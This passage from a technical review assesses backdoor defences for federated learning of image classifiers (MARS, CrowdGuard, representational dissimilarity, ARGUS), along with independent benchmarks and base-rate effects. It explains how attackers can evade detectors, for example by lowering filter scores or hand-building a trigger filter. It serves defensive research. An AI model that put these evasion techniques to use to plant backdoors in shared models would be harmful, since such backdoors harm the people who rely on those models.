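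The Lipschitz argument limits the amplification of the whole network, and the layers can combine in many ways to reach the same total. If a backdoor needs ten times the usual amplification, one filter could be ten times as strong, or each of ResNet-18's 17 main convolutional layers could amplify the trigger's signal by 14.5% more than usual, since $1.145^{17}$ is about 10. A filter that is 14.5% stronger than its neighbours would hardly stand out. *BAN* (2024), which presents another backdoor defence, likewise criticises the channel-based method for not establishing how one channel's Lipschitz constant relates to the whole network's. It adds that Lipschitz constants estimated from data are usually too high.

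A trigger with a greater length also needs less amplification. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3 by 3 colour patch changes 27 values, so its length is at most $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$. A faint pattern that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.1 has a length of 5.5, so it needs no more amplification than the patch, even though it is harder to see.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that if a ReLU network has learned one poisoned example, an attacker can trigger the backdoor by adding a copy of that example, multiplied by a large enough factor, to any input. The trigger is then strong enough that no filter has to amplify it unusually. This result has limited relevance to image classifiers because pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how much an attacker can scale up the trigger.

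*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) provides more direct evidence against the premise. It reports that backdoor training normally enlarges the weights of a few neurons but can instead spread the backdoor across the whole model. Such a backdoor could defeat a rule that looks for a few strong filters. MARS may do better than CLP here because it compares clients' lists with one another and might detect a small rise in many of the top scores. Wan and colleagues did not test this attack.

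### When the malicious clients have the lower scores

Wan and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about MARS and adds a penalty on the filters' scores to the training objective. With a penalty weight of 0.01 or less, the server still caught every malicious client. At weights of 0.05 and 0.1, the malicious clients' scores fell below those of the honest clients, so the server accepted all the malicious clients and excluded at least 97.5% of the honest ones. The global model then assigned every image to the attacker's class. Its accuracy fell to 10%, so the training had failed, although anyone with a few test images would notice.

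Wan and colleagues argue that earlier defences fail because they rely on statistics that attackers can imitate, but this test shows that attackers can control amplification scores too. They respond by keeping the larger group instead of the lower-scoring one. This version caught every malicious client at all five penalty weights they tried, so the two groups remained distinguishable even when the attacker pushed its scores down. But keeping the larger group requires an honest majority, which MARS was supposed to make unnecessary. They tested no weights between 0.01 and 0.05, where the malicious scores must pass from above the honest ones to below them and the groups may be hardest to separate.

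The lower-scoring group can also be the malicious one even when nobody tries to manipulate the scores. To save time, MARS does not score the final classification layer. When malicious clients changed only that layer, the server accepted all of them and excluded every honest client. The backdoor did not work, as in FLTracer's test of a similar attack, but the model's accuracy was 82.74%, compared with 85.33% under plain averaging. When the classification layer was scored too, the server caught all the malicious clients but still flagged 25% of honest ones.

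The honest clients in this test must have scored higher than the malicious clients, who had left their convolutional layers unchanged. Ordinary training had evidently raised the honest clients' scores, so a high score may partly reflect how much a client has trained. An honest client that trains for longer than the others could therefore look malicious.

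## CrowdGuard and representational dissimilarity: comparing layer outputs instead of kernels

All the detectors described so far, from ARIBA to MARS, judge clients by the weights they send. Another approach is to run the clients' models on images and compare the layers' outputs. In *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024), the clients test one another's models on their own data. In the method of Zhang, Xue and colleagues (a different team from the one behind FLTracer), the server tests the models on its own images.

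### The same function with the filters in a different order

Weights indicate a network's behaviour only indirectly, because two networks with different weights can compute the same function. Suppose network A has a layer with two filters, (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the next layer multiplies their outputs by 3 and 2 respectively and adds the results. Network B has the same filters in the opposite order, and the weights in its next layer are also swapped. The table shows what both networks compute for an input of (4, 1).

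| Network | First filter's output | Second filter's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 19 |
| B | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 19 |

The results agree for every input, but a server comparing the filters in first position would find a cosine similarity of 0.

*Fed2* (2021) describes such a reordering with a permutation matrix $\Pi$, which rearranges the rows of one layer's weights and the columns of the next:

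$$W_l' = \Pi^{\top} W_l, \qquad W_{l+1}' = W_{l+1}\Pi$$

The two changes cancel because $\Pi\Pi^{\top}$ is the identity matrix and ReLU applies the same function to every channel. A layer with 64 filters has about $10^{89}$ possible filter orderings.

Within a round, this affects kernel comparison much less, because all clients start from the same weights. To get from network A to network B, a client would have to move one weight from −1 to 1 and another from 1 to −1, but a few passes of training usually change weights only slightly. An attacker also gains nothing by deliberately reordering filters, because the reordered kernels would stand out.

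Starting from shared weights does not guarantee that filters keep the same role. *Federated Learning with Position-Aware Neurons* (2022) argues that the more clients' data differ, the further neurons fall out of alignment during local training. *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (2021) measured how often neurons at the same position in two models responded most strongly to the same class. A training method meant to preserve the global model's knowledge improved this agreement significantly with non-IID data but made little difference with IID data. The measurements cover fully connected layers near the output, so they are only indirect evidence about convolution kernels.

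A server could match the filters before comparing them. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* suggests matching neurons that belong to the same circuit before averaging. However, *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2020) warns that similar weights may carry different features, and that matching neurons by their outputs requires shared data. Matching also makes detection harder because it selects the order in which a malicious client's kernels appear most normal.

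### How CrowdGuard scores a model

In each round, every client receives the other clients' models and runs them, along with the global model, on its own images. For each image and layer, the client measures the distance between each local model's output and the global model's. It uses cosine distance, which detects changes in direction, and Euclidean distance, which also detects changes in size. If the global model's output is (3, 4) and a local model's is (6, 8), the cosine distance is 0 and the Euclidean distance is 5.

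Rieger and colleagues found that these distances alone did not clearly separate poisoned models from honest ones. The validating client therefore divides each distance by the corresponding distance for its own model, subtracts 1 and squares the result while keeping the sign:

$$r = \frac{d(\text{tested model},\ \text{global model})}{d(\text{own model},\ \text{global model})}, \qquad h = \operatorname{sign}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2$$

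Suppose the client's own model is 0.020 from the global model, an honest model 0.022 and a poisoned model 0.050. Dividing the other two distances by the client's own gives 1.1 and 2.5, and subtracting 1 and squaring gives scores of 0.01 and 2.25. Squaring widens the gap between the honest and poisoned models, but it also widens the gap between honest models when one has unusual data. An honest model with unusual data at a distance of 0.040 would score 1.

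For each layer, the client averages the scores over the images of each class to get the Hidden Layer Backdoor Inspection Metric (HLBIM). The network in the CIFAR-10 tests provides six layer outputs, so a client with images from all ten classes gets 60 values per model for each type of distance. The client then uses PCA to reduce them to one number per model.

### Tests and votes

As long as most clients are honest, Rieger and colleagues expect the model with the median number to be honest. Without an attack, the other models should scatter similarly above and below it. The client compares the two sides with three statistical tests:

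- Student's t-test compares the average distances from the median.
- Levene's test compares their variances.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two distributions as a whole.

Each test raises an alarm at a significance level of 0.01. The client also checks for single extreme values with a boxplot rule, based on the interquartile range, and a limit of three standard deviations. If any check raises an alarm, the client divides the models into two clusters, rejects the smaller one and tests the rest again. It stops when there are no more alarms or it has rejected nearly half of the models. Repeating the tests lets it find several different backdoors in one round. The client runs the whole procedure once for each type of distance and votes against every model it rejects in either run.

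A single client's vote is not very reliable. With 20 honest models and normally distributed values, the usual boxplot limits alone would raise a false alarm at least 13% of the time. The server therefore combines the clients' votes. It divides their lists of votes into two clusters, keeps the larger cluster, and adopts the most common list in it.

The two-step method can catch poisoned models that a simple majority vote on each model misses. If nine of 20 clients are malicious and vote to accept everything, and one of the 11 honest clients fails to recognise a poisoned model, only ten clients vote against that model, which is not a majority. In a test of this case, the majority vote caught eight of the nine poisoned models and the two-step method caught all nine.

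The second step also has a weakness, because it counts only identical lists. Suppose the nine malicious clients vote honestly except that they all accept one particular poisoned model. Their lists are then similar enough to the honest ones to stay in the larger cluster. If three honest clients each make a different mistake, only eight identical correct lists remain, and the server could adopt the list shared by the nine malicious clients. Rieger and colleagues say that the second step prevents this type of manipulation, but their comparison of voting rules does not include this case.

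### What protects the models and data

A client that receives other clients' models could try to extract information about their training data. CrowdGuard prevents this by running the tests in trusted execution environments (TEEs), such as Intel's SGX. A TEE is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Before sending a model, the sender can check which code the receiving TEE is running. Each client's images stay on its own machine.

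The server combines the votes and averages the accepted models in a TEE as well, so its operator cannot inspect individual updates. A server could run a kernel comparison in a TEE too.

The TEEs keep the models secret, but a malicious client can still vote dishonestly by supplying false images to its own TEE. Rieger and colleagues exclude attacks on the TEEs themselves, noting that known attacks extract fewer than 100 bytes per second. At that rate, stealing a full ResNet-18 would take more than five days, but a 32-byte encryption key could take less than a second.

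The exchange also takes a lot of bandwidth and computing time. With 20 clients each testing the other 19 clients' models, the server must send 380 copies per round, or about 17 gigabytes for ResNet-18 models of about 45 megabytes each. Testing 20 models took an average of 29.5 seconds per client in a TEE and 12.8 seconds on a graphics processor without a TEE. This is acceptable for a few hospitals training a model together, but less so for thousands of phones.

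A server could ask only some clients to vote, but malicious clients might then form a majority of the voters. If 40% of 1,000 clients are malicious, they outnumber the honest ones in about 5% of randomly chosen groups of 50 voters. According to a conference presentation by Rieger and colleagues (2024), Intel's federated learning framework OpenFL includes CrowdGuard.

### CrowdGuard's results

The default test used a lightweight ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 11 honest and 9 malicious clients. Each client had 2,560 images, and each honest client's images all came from one class. The malicious clients poisoned 10% of their data with a semantic backdoor (cars in front of a striped background) and used a training penalty to keep their models close to the global one. The table shows the results for one round.

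| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Accuracy on clean images | TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 61.5% | – |
| Median of each weight | 0.0% | 10.0% | – |
| FoolsGold | 0.0% | 10.0% | 100% / 91% |
| Krum (keeps one client's model) | 100.0% | 63.8% | 88.9% / 100% |
| Auror (clusters selected weights) | 80.0% | 68.4% | 0% / 0% |
| CrowdGuard | 0.0% | 62.0% | 100% / 0% |

Krum's rates mean that the one model it kept was malicious. The backdoor accuracies were probably measured on very few images, since Zhang, Xue and colleagues count only 12 cars of this kind in CIFAR-10.

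Rieger and colleagues also report a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% in dozens of variations, including patch triggers, swapped labels, shares of poisoned data from 10% to 90%, and up to 49 malicious clients out of 100. In one test, each of ten clients had a class that no other client had, and CrowdGuard still identified all four attackers. This is impressive because honest clients with unique data usually cause the most false alarms.

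The only reported failure was in the first round of training with a randomly initialised model. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the table gives a TPR and FPR of 100%, which would mean it rejected every model. The backdoor had no effect in that round.

Rieger and colleagues tested two ways an informed attacker could hide. In the first, which was already part of the default test, the attacker penalized distance from the global model's weights during training. In the second, the attacker trained an honest model and then imitated its layer outputs. CrowdGuard detected both, mainly, they argue, because the attacker had no access to the other clients' images.

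### Representational dissimilarity

Zhang, Xue and colleagues compare how the models distinguish between images. The server needs a small set of clean test images from every class and uses 100 per class, or 1,000 in total for CIFAR-10. It runs each client's model on them and computes the cosine distance between the output vectors for every pair of images. These distances form the client's representational dissimilarity matrix, which covers 499,500 different pairs for 1,000 images. The distance between two clients is 1 minus the correlation between their matrices.

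Here is an example with three images.

| Client | Dog and cat | Dog and car | Cat and car | Distance from client A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.26 |

B's distances are half as large as A's but follow the same pattern, so the server treats the two clients as identical. C's outputs for the dog and the car are similar, which makes it an outlier.

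This comparison would work even if the filters were in a different order. For the inputs (4, 1) and (2, 1), the filters in network A from the earlier example give (3, 5) and (1, 3), and those in network B give (5, 3) and (3, 1). In both networks, the cosine distance between the two responses is 0.024. CrowdGuard instead compares a local model directly with the global one. If A and B were those two models, the cosine distance for the first input would be 0.12, even though they compute the same function. CrowdGuard therefore also benefits from the shared starting model.

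The advantage matters less in Zhang, Xue and colleagues' own method. They describe the vectors as the model's outputs and do not mention hidden layers. A classifier has one final output per class, in a fixed order that does not depend on how its filters are arranged.

### Removing the outliers

To find outliers, the server computes each client's local outlier factor (LOF), the density-based score that FLD rejected in favour of COF. It compares each client with its k nearest neighbours, where k is half the number of remaining clients, and excludes clients that score above 1.5. It then recalculates the scores without them and repeats until no client exceeds the threshold. This helps when several attackers are close together, because removing one can expose the others.

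A threshold of 1.5 can be too high if the data vary or there are many attackers, so after the first pass, the server looks at the remaining clients whose average distance from the others is above the mean. If these clients are far enough away, it lowers the threshold to their average LOF and searches again.

"Far enough" means further than any honest client was in the early rounds, so the server has to assume that nobody attacks in those rounds. An early attacker could raise the limit and prevent the server from lowering the threshold later.

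### Results for representational dissimilarity

The main tests used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and either IID data or fairly even non-IID data ($d = 0.9$). The networks included ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and smaller convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Attackers used a square trigger, poisoned 20% of their images and inserted the backdoor in a single round. The attackers trained for ten passes and the honest clients for five, which may have made the attackers easier to detect.

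For CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, the FPR and miss rate both averaged 3%. The detailed scores imply that the method missed one of 30 malicious updates and flagged three of 120 honest ones. Across all five datasets, two of which contained text, the FPR with non-IID data averaged 1.6% and the miss rate averaged 0.6%.

In another test, the attackers inserted the backdoor over many rounds. Averaged over malicious shares from 10% to 40%, the attack success rate on non-IID CIFAR-10 was 1.8%. The global models had trained for only 20 rounds and reached about 66% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so this test does not cover attacks on a converged model. Detection took 5.6 seconds per round.

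The method also caught every attacker who penalised the distance between their update and the honest average, a penalty meant to evade defences that compare weights. Zhang, Xue and colleagues did not test an attacker who imitates honest outputs, but they argue that such an attacker would have to weaken the backdoor until it was harmless.

### What weights and outputs can each miss

A backdoor normally leaves the model's predictions on clean images unchanged, and neither method requires images with the trigger. Both therefore rely on the backdoor changing something other than the predicted class. Two models can choose the same class with different confidence, and their hidden layers can produce different outputs even when their final outputs agree. In one of Rieger and colleagues' tests, backdoor accuracy was 80% with BaFFLe, which looks for changes in the global model's prediction errors,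 and 0% with CrowdGuard.

However, a carefully built backdoor could leave the hidden layers' outputs on clean images unchanged too. Suppose the trigger is a greyscale checkerboard of five white pixels (value 1) and four black ones (value 0). The attacker takes an inactive filter and gives it weights of 1 for the white positions and −1 for the black ones, with a bias of −4.5. The trigger produces 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. Any patch with less than 87.5% of the checkerboard's contrast produces a negative number, which ReLU turns into zero. If the clean images contain only such patches, their later outputs don't change, but a server comparing kernels could notice the new weights. Ordinary training on poisoned images is unlikely to produce such a clean separation, but an attacker can also set weights by hand.

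Changes too small to stand out in individual weights can add up to a large change in a layer's output. A filter with 512 kernels of nine weights each has 4,608 weights. If an attacker raises each weight by 0.001 and all the inputs are 1, the filter's output rises by about 4.6. Yet if honest clients' weights have a standard deviation of 0.001 at each position, none of the individual changes looks unusual.

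The choice also depends on what data are available. Kernel comparison needs no images, but differences in deep kernels are hard to interpret. Outputs are easier to interpret because the server can see which classes a model treats differently, but someone has to supply suitable images. Rieger and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that the server has any. If it does, an attacker who obtained those images could train its model to behave normally on them.

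Neither team compared its method experimentally with ARIBA or FLTracer, and the tests used different attacks and data. The reported rates therefore cannot show whether layer outputs or kernels are better evidence of a backdoor.

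## How far the reported detection rates can be relied on

The detection rates for ARIBA, FLD, FLTracer and MARS all come from the methods' own designers. No independent results for the four are known from work in 2025 and 2026, though some may exist. Other researchers have tested similar defences and found that some did no better than chance.

### Tests by other researchers

In *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues tested six detectors, none of them among the four, on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. An attacker controlled ten of 100 clients, and the server drew ten clients at random each round. The data was non-IID with $d = 0.5$, as in most of FLTracer's tests. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds. The table shows the results for a fixed patch trigger, which succeeded 58.2% of the time under plain averaging.

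| Detector | TPR | Share of flagged clients that were malicious | Attack success rate | FPR in rounds without attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 84.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 68.2% | 25.6% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 26.3% | 39.0% | 7.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 10.7% | 81.6% | 99.1% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 40.0% | 51.9% | 5% |

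The TPR and the share of flagged clients that were malicious cover only rounds with at least one attacker. The attack success rate is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, including any in which the server drew no malicious client. Rounds with an attacker averaged about 1.5 malicious clients among ten, so a server that flagged clients at random would be right about 15% of the time. FLAME, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator were right less often than that. In the last column, each of the three also flagged a larger share of honest clients than of malicious ones. (The paper does not name the dataset for that column, but the accuracy reported with it fits CIFAR-10.) The backdoor worked better with FLAME than with no defence, probably because the server was mainly excluding honest clients.

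Multi-Krum performed best, but in this version the server is given the number of malicious clients in the round and flags exactly that many, so it cannot raise a false alarm in a round with no malicious clients.

The ranking changed completely on handwriting data split by writer. Against the same kind of attack, Multi-Krum's TPR fell to 26.3% and DeepSight's rose to 93.7%.

FLDetector, which compares each client with its own history, had the same true positive rate and precision on CIFAR-10 for all five attacks that Dao and colleagues tried, so the clients it flagged apparently depended little on the attack. Other history-based checks, including FLTracer's, may have the same problem, because random sampling leaves long gaps in each client's record.

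Defences with a high TPR did not always stop the attack. Multi-Krum caught 81.8% of the malicious clients in an IBA attack, which optimises its trigger against the global model, yet the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. This was partly because the trigger already worked on up to 60% of test images before the attacker had poisoned anything, which no method that inspects updates can prevent.

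Dao and colleagues also found errors in published attack code, including one in 3DFed that weakens the DeepSight defence. The main evidence for MARS comes from 3DFed. The error would not change MARS's own detection rate, but it could make DeepSight look worse in a comparison that uses the same code.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, assumed a much stronger attacker, who sees all the honest updates before sending its own. They ran seven defences with 20 clients, again on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, and all seven failed:

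- With one malicious client: Krum, a limit on the length of each update, and fine-tuning the global model on clean images.
- With two: FLAME and two versions of median of means, which averages updates in random groups and takes the median of the averages.
- With four: Multi-Metrics, which scores updates by three measures of distance.

At those numbers, the attack success rate was 55.6% against FLAME and between 87% and 99.8% against the others. Fenaux and colleagues also designed an attack on MARS but did not run it. They expect it to work because MARS relies on principles similar to those of Krum and Multi-Metrics. In Wan and colleagues' own test of a similar idea, MARS still caught every attacker when it kept the larger group of clients.

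Their explanation for the failures is that detectors catch malicious updates that lie far from the honest ones, while fine-tuning removes backdoors from updates that lie close to them. An attacker who knows which defence the server uses can therefore choose updates in the range it misses. Krum was one exception in Dao and colleagues' tests. It held a repeated attack without scaling to a 5.1% success rate, but a single scaled attack, whose updates are much further from the honest ones, succeeded 75.8% of the time.

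Fenaux and colleagues propose combining a detector with fine-tuning, and three of their combinations withstood every attack they tried. These results, too, come from the people who designed the defence. The server also needs its own clean images, 2,000 in the main example.

Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues found that backdoors confined to a few layers can get past existing defences (*Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, 2026).

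### Tests without a central server

In decentralised learning, each participant exchanges models with a few neighbours and averages the ones it accepts. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, ARGUS, with Multi-Krum and two defences built for this setting. The tests used 16 participants with three neighbours each, and two participants were malicious. On CIFAR-10 at $d = 0.5$, the attack succeeded 72.4% of the time without a defence, 15.1% with Multi-Krum and 1.7% with ARGUS.

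Multi-Krum's 15.1% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so a single run could have made it look excellent or poor. This matters for ARIBA because its published results all come from one random seed.

In ARGUS, each participant tries to reconstruct a trigger from every model it receives, then asks the sender's other neighbours whether they have found a similar one. This comparison is needed because honest models often look backdoored. For example, a participant whose images are mostly cats sends a model that tends to predict "cat", and a neighbour can mistake this for a backdoor targeting that class. Neighbours reconstruct similar patterns from a backdoored model, whereas the patterns they reconstruct from an honest one look random and differ from each other.

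Without the second step, participants rejected 43.5% of all updates with IID data and 82% at $d = 0.25$, although only an eighth of the participants were malicious. With the second step, the rate at $d = 0.25$ fell to 14%. So unusual data caused most of the rejections, and a second kind of evidence prevented nearly all of those. Kernel scores have no obvious equivalent to this second step, because an unusual kernel looks the same to everyone who has the same set of models.

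None of the four methods appears in these tests or among the 13 defences in *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026). *BackDFL* found that defences in decentralised learning can fail when as few as 15% of participants are malicious, especially with non-IID data. Papers that propose new defences have not tested the four methods either. For example, Abacha and colleagues compared FedSurrogate with seven other methods, but with none of these four.

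### One detector, different results

FLAME appears in so many papers that its results show how much the test conditions matter. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10.

| Tests by | Malicious clients per round | $d$ | Attack | FLAME's TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (FLTracer) | 1 of 10 | 0.5 | BadNets | 67% |
| Abacha and colleagues | 4 of 20 | 0.5 | Patch trigger | At least 99.8% |
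| Wan and colleagues | 4 of 20 | 0.9 | Model replacement | 100% |
| Wan and colleagues | 4 of 20 | 0.9 | 3DFed | 2.5% |
| Dao and colleagues | 1 of 10 on average | 0.5 | Patch trigger | 11.5% |

Three of the rows have the same $d$ and a similar attack, but their TPR ranges from 11.5% to almost 100%. The tests also differ in the number of images per client, how long the malicious clients train, how much of their data they poison and how far the model has converged, any of which could affect the rate.

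If one paper reports a TPR of 99% for its detector and another reports 90% for a different one, the difference may be due more to the tests than to the detectors. Comparisons within a paper are more informative, though they may favor the paper's own method, which its designers know best how to tune.

Even a detailed report of $d$ covers only differences in the mix of classes between clients. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) also varied the features (for example, by giving each client different people's handwriting) and the amount of data. They tested nine detection methods in six non-IID settings and found that performance fell significantly. They conclude that methods of this kind cannot protect federated learning from backdoors.

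That conclusion is sweeping for a study that relies mainly on one attack, DBA. Ye and colleagues reply that a defence that fails against DBA will do even worse against more advanced attacks. They also describe a case in which detection may be impossible in principle. If each honest client has images of a single class, and a malicious client has unusual images that it labels as a single class, then every client is teaching the model to assign one label to its data.

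The choice of dataset can also make a method look better than it is. *Decoding FL Defenses*, a survey of 50 papers, found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, whose digits are so easy to classify that models trained on them resist attacks unusually well. ARIBA, FLD, FLTracer and MARS avoid this problem because all four were also tested on CIFAR-10. The survey also found that about 40% of the papers used only simple attacks.

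*When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, reports that one published defence did not transfer to its tests and that published results are hard to reproduce without the original code. Several defences cut an attack's success rate from 99.9% to between 40% and 59% on one of its datasets, but all of them failed against the same trigger on another. FLTracer's code is public, so it could be tested independently.

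### How many flagged clients are malicious

Suppose a detector's rates were known exactly. A server would still need to know how common malicious clients are before it could interpret a flag. If $p$ is the malicious share of all updates, the share of flagged updates that are malicious is

$$\frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

With the same TPR and FPR, the share of flagged updates that are malicious depends on how many clients are malicious. FLTracer's averages with non-IID data are close to a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 2.3%. At those rates, if one client in ten is malicious, the server flags 990 malicious updates and 207 honest ones out of 10,000, so 83% of the flagged updates are malicious. If one in 100 is malicious, it flags 99 malicious updates and about 228 honest ones, and the share drops to 30%.

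The table includes two other false positive rates from FLTracer's tests, 0.02% for IID data and 8% for non-IID data without an attack. The true positive rate is 99% throughout.

| Malicious share | FPR 0.02% | FPR 2.3% | FPR 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Over 99.9% | 97% | 89% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 83% | 58% |
| 1% | 98% | 30% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 83% | 4% | 1% |

In most tests, 10% to 40% of the clients are malicious. That may be realistic for ten hospitals, where a single compromised participant makes up 10%. It is much less realistic for a million phones, because an attacker would need to control 100,000 of them to reach 10%. If 0.1% of clients were malicious and the false positive rate were 2.3%, 96% of the flagged updates would come from honest clients.

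This may be acceptable if the server only leaves an update out of one round, but it would be a poor basis for banning a client or accusing its owner.

The calculation also treats the TPR and FPR as fixed, but they can change with the share of clients that are malicious. In tests by Zhang, Xue and colleagues, a defence called Spectral kept a backdoor's success rate low when up to 20% of clients were malicious, but the success rate was 54.6% when 30% were.

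### Errors over many rounds

The reported rates apply to single updates, but training takes hundreds of rounds. Suppose one malicious client takes part in each of 100 rounds and the detector has a true positive rate of 99%. If the detector's errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of catching every malicious update. An attacker who enlarges the malicious update may need only one to get through, while a backdoor that builds up gradually needs many.

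False alarms also add up over rounds. If the server draws ten of 100 clients per round for 100 rounds, each client takes part about ten times. With a false positive rate of 2.3%, an honest client has a 21% chance of losing at least one of its ten contributions. For a hospital that takes part in all 100 rounds, the chance of losing at least one is 90%.

These figures also assume that errors are independent from round to round. An FPR of 2.3% could also mean that the server excludes the same honest client out of 43 in every round and never excludes the others. The average would be the same, but the model would learn nothing from that client. Since a client's data changes little between rounds, false alarms probably fall on some clients more often than others, though not always on the same ones. Papers could show how they are distributed by reporting false alarms for each client.

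False rejections do more harm when a server bans the clients it rejects. In Biswas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ARGUS rejected 1.1% of honest updates and accepted 20% of malicious ones. If one rejection led to a permanent ban, a participant would lose more than 40% of its honest neighbours within 50 rounds.

ARGUS bans a neighbour only after repeated rejections. Biswas and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent between rounds, the chance of having banned a given honest neighbour after 50 rounds is at most 0.02%, and the chance of having kept a given malicious one is below 0.01%. Errors in their experiments were slightly correlated between rounds, but both limits stay under 1% when this is included. Repeated testing can therefore produce reliable decisions from mediocre detection rates, provided that the errors do not keep affecting the same honest clients.

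The number of rounds also limits how precisely a test can measure a rate. With 100 malicious updates, a detector whose true TPR is 97% has about a 19% chance of missing at most one, so a reported 99% could easily come from such a detector.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

A single client's update can reveal information about its training data. Secure aggregation protects clients by letting the server see only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot compare kernels between clients.

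In a common form of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 2, 3 and 10, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 117 becomes 17 and −19 becomes 81. The secret numbers are 40 for A and B, 75 for A and C, and 18 for B and C.

| Client | Calculation | Sent to the server |
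|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 40 + 75 = 117 | 17 |
| B | 3 − 40 + 18 = −19 | 81 |
| C | 10 − 75 − 18 = −83 | 17 |

The three numbers sent add up to 115, which becomes 15, the correct sum of 2, 3 and 10. Each secret number is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. But A and C send the same number even though their updates are quite different. The server can no longer tell whose update is unusual, and the same is true for every weight of every kernel.

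FLD's encrypted version avoids this by adding the same random numbers to every client's weights. This preserves the differences between clients but lets a second party see them all.

Clients could reduce the conflict by using zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Fenaux and colleagues note that a client can efficiently use such a proof to show that its update does not exceed a maximum length. However, a single malicious client defeated this length limit in their tests. The result of a kernel comparison is harder to prove this way because it depends on the other clients' kernels. MARS's filter scores depend on only one model, so a client could in principle prove that its scores are below a limit, but the server would then have to use a fixed limit instead of comparing scores.

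The server could also apply secure aggregation within small groups and compare the groups' averages, but this weakens the signal. If one client in a group of five shifts a weight by ten times the standard deviation among honest clients, the group's average shifts by twice that standard deviation. The standard deviation among honest groups' averages is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, so the shift is about 4.5 times as large as it, instead of ten. If the server excludes the group, it also loses four honest clients. Each client also has less privacy, because it is easier to infer something about one update from a sum of five than from a sum of 100.

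A trusted execution environment like CrowdGuard's would preserve the full comparison, but it would have to process about 450 megabytes of weights per round for ten ResNet-18 models, and the clients would have to trust the hardware.

Finally, the server can repair the global model, which it has access to anyway, and leave the updates unchanged. CLP, the pruning method that MARS builds on, needs only one model and no images. Repair cannot identify which client sent the backdoor, so a malicious client can reinsert it in the next round.
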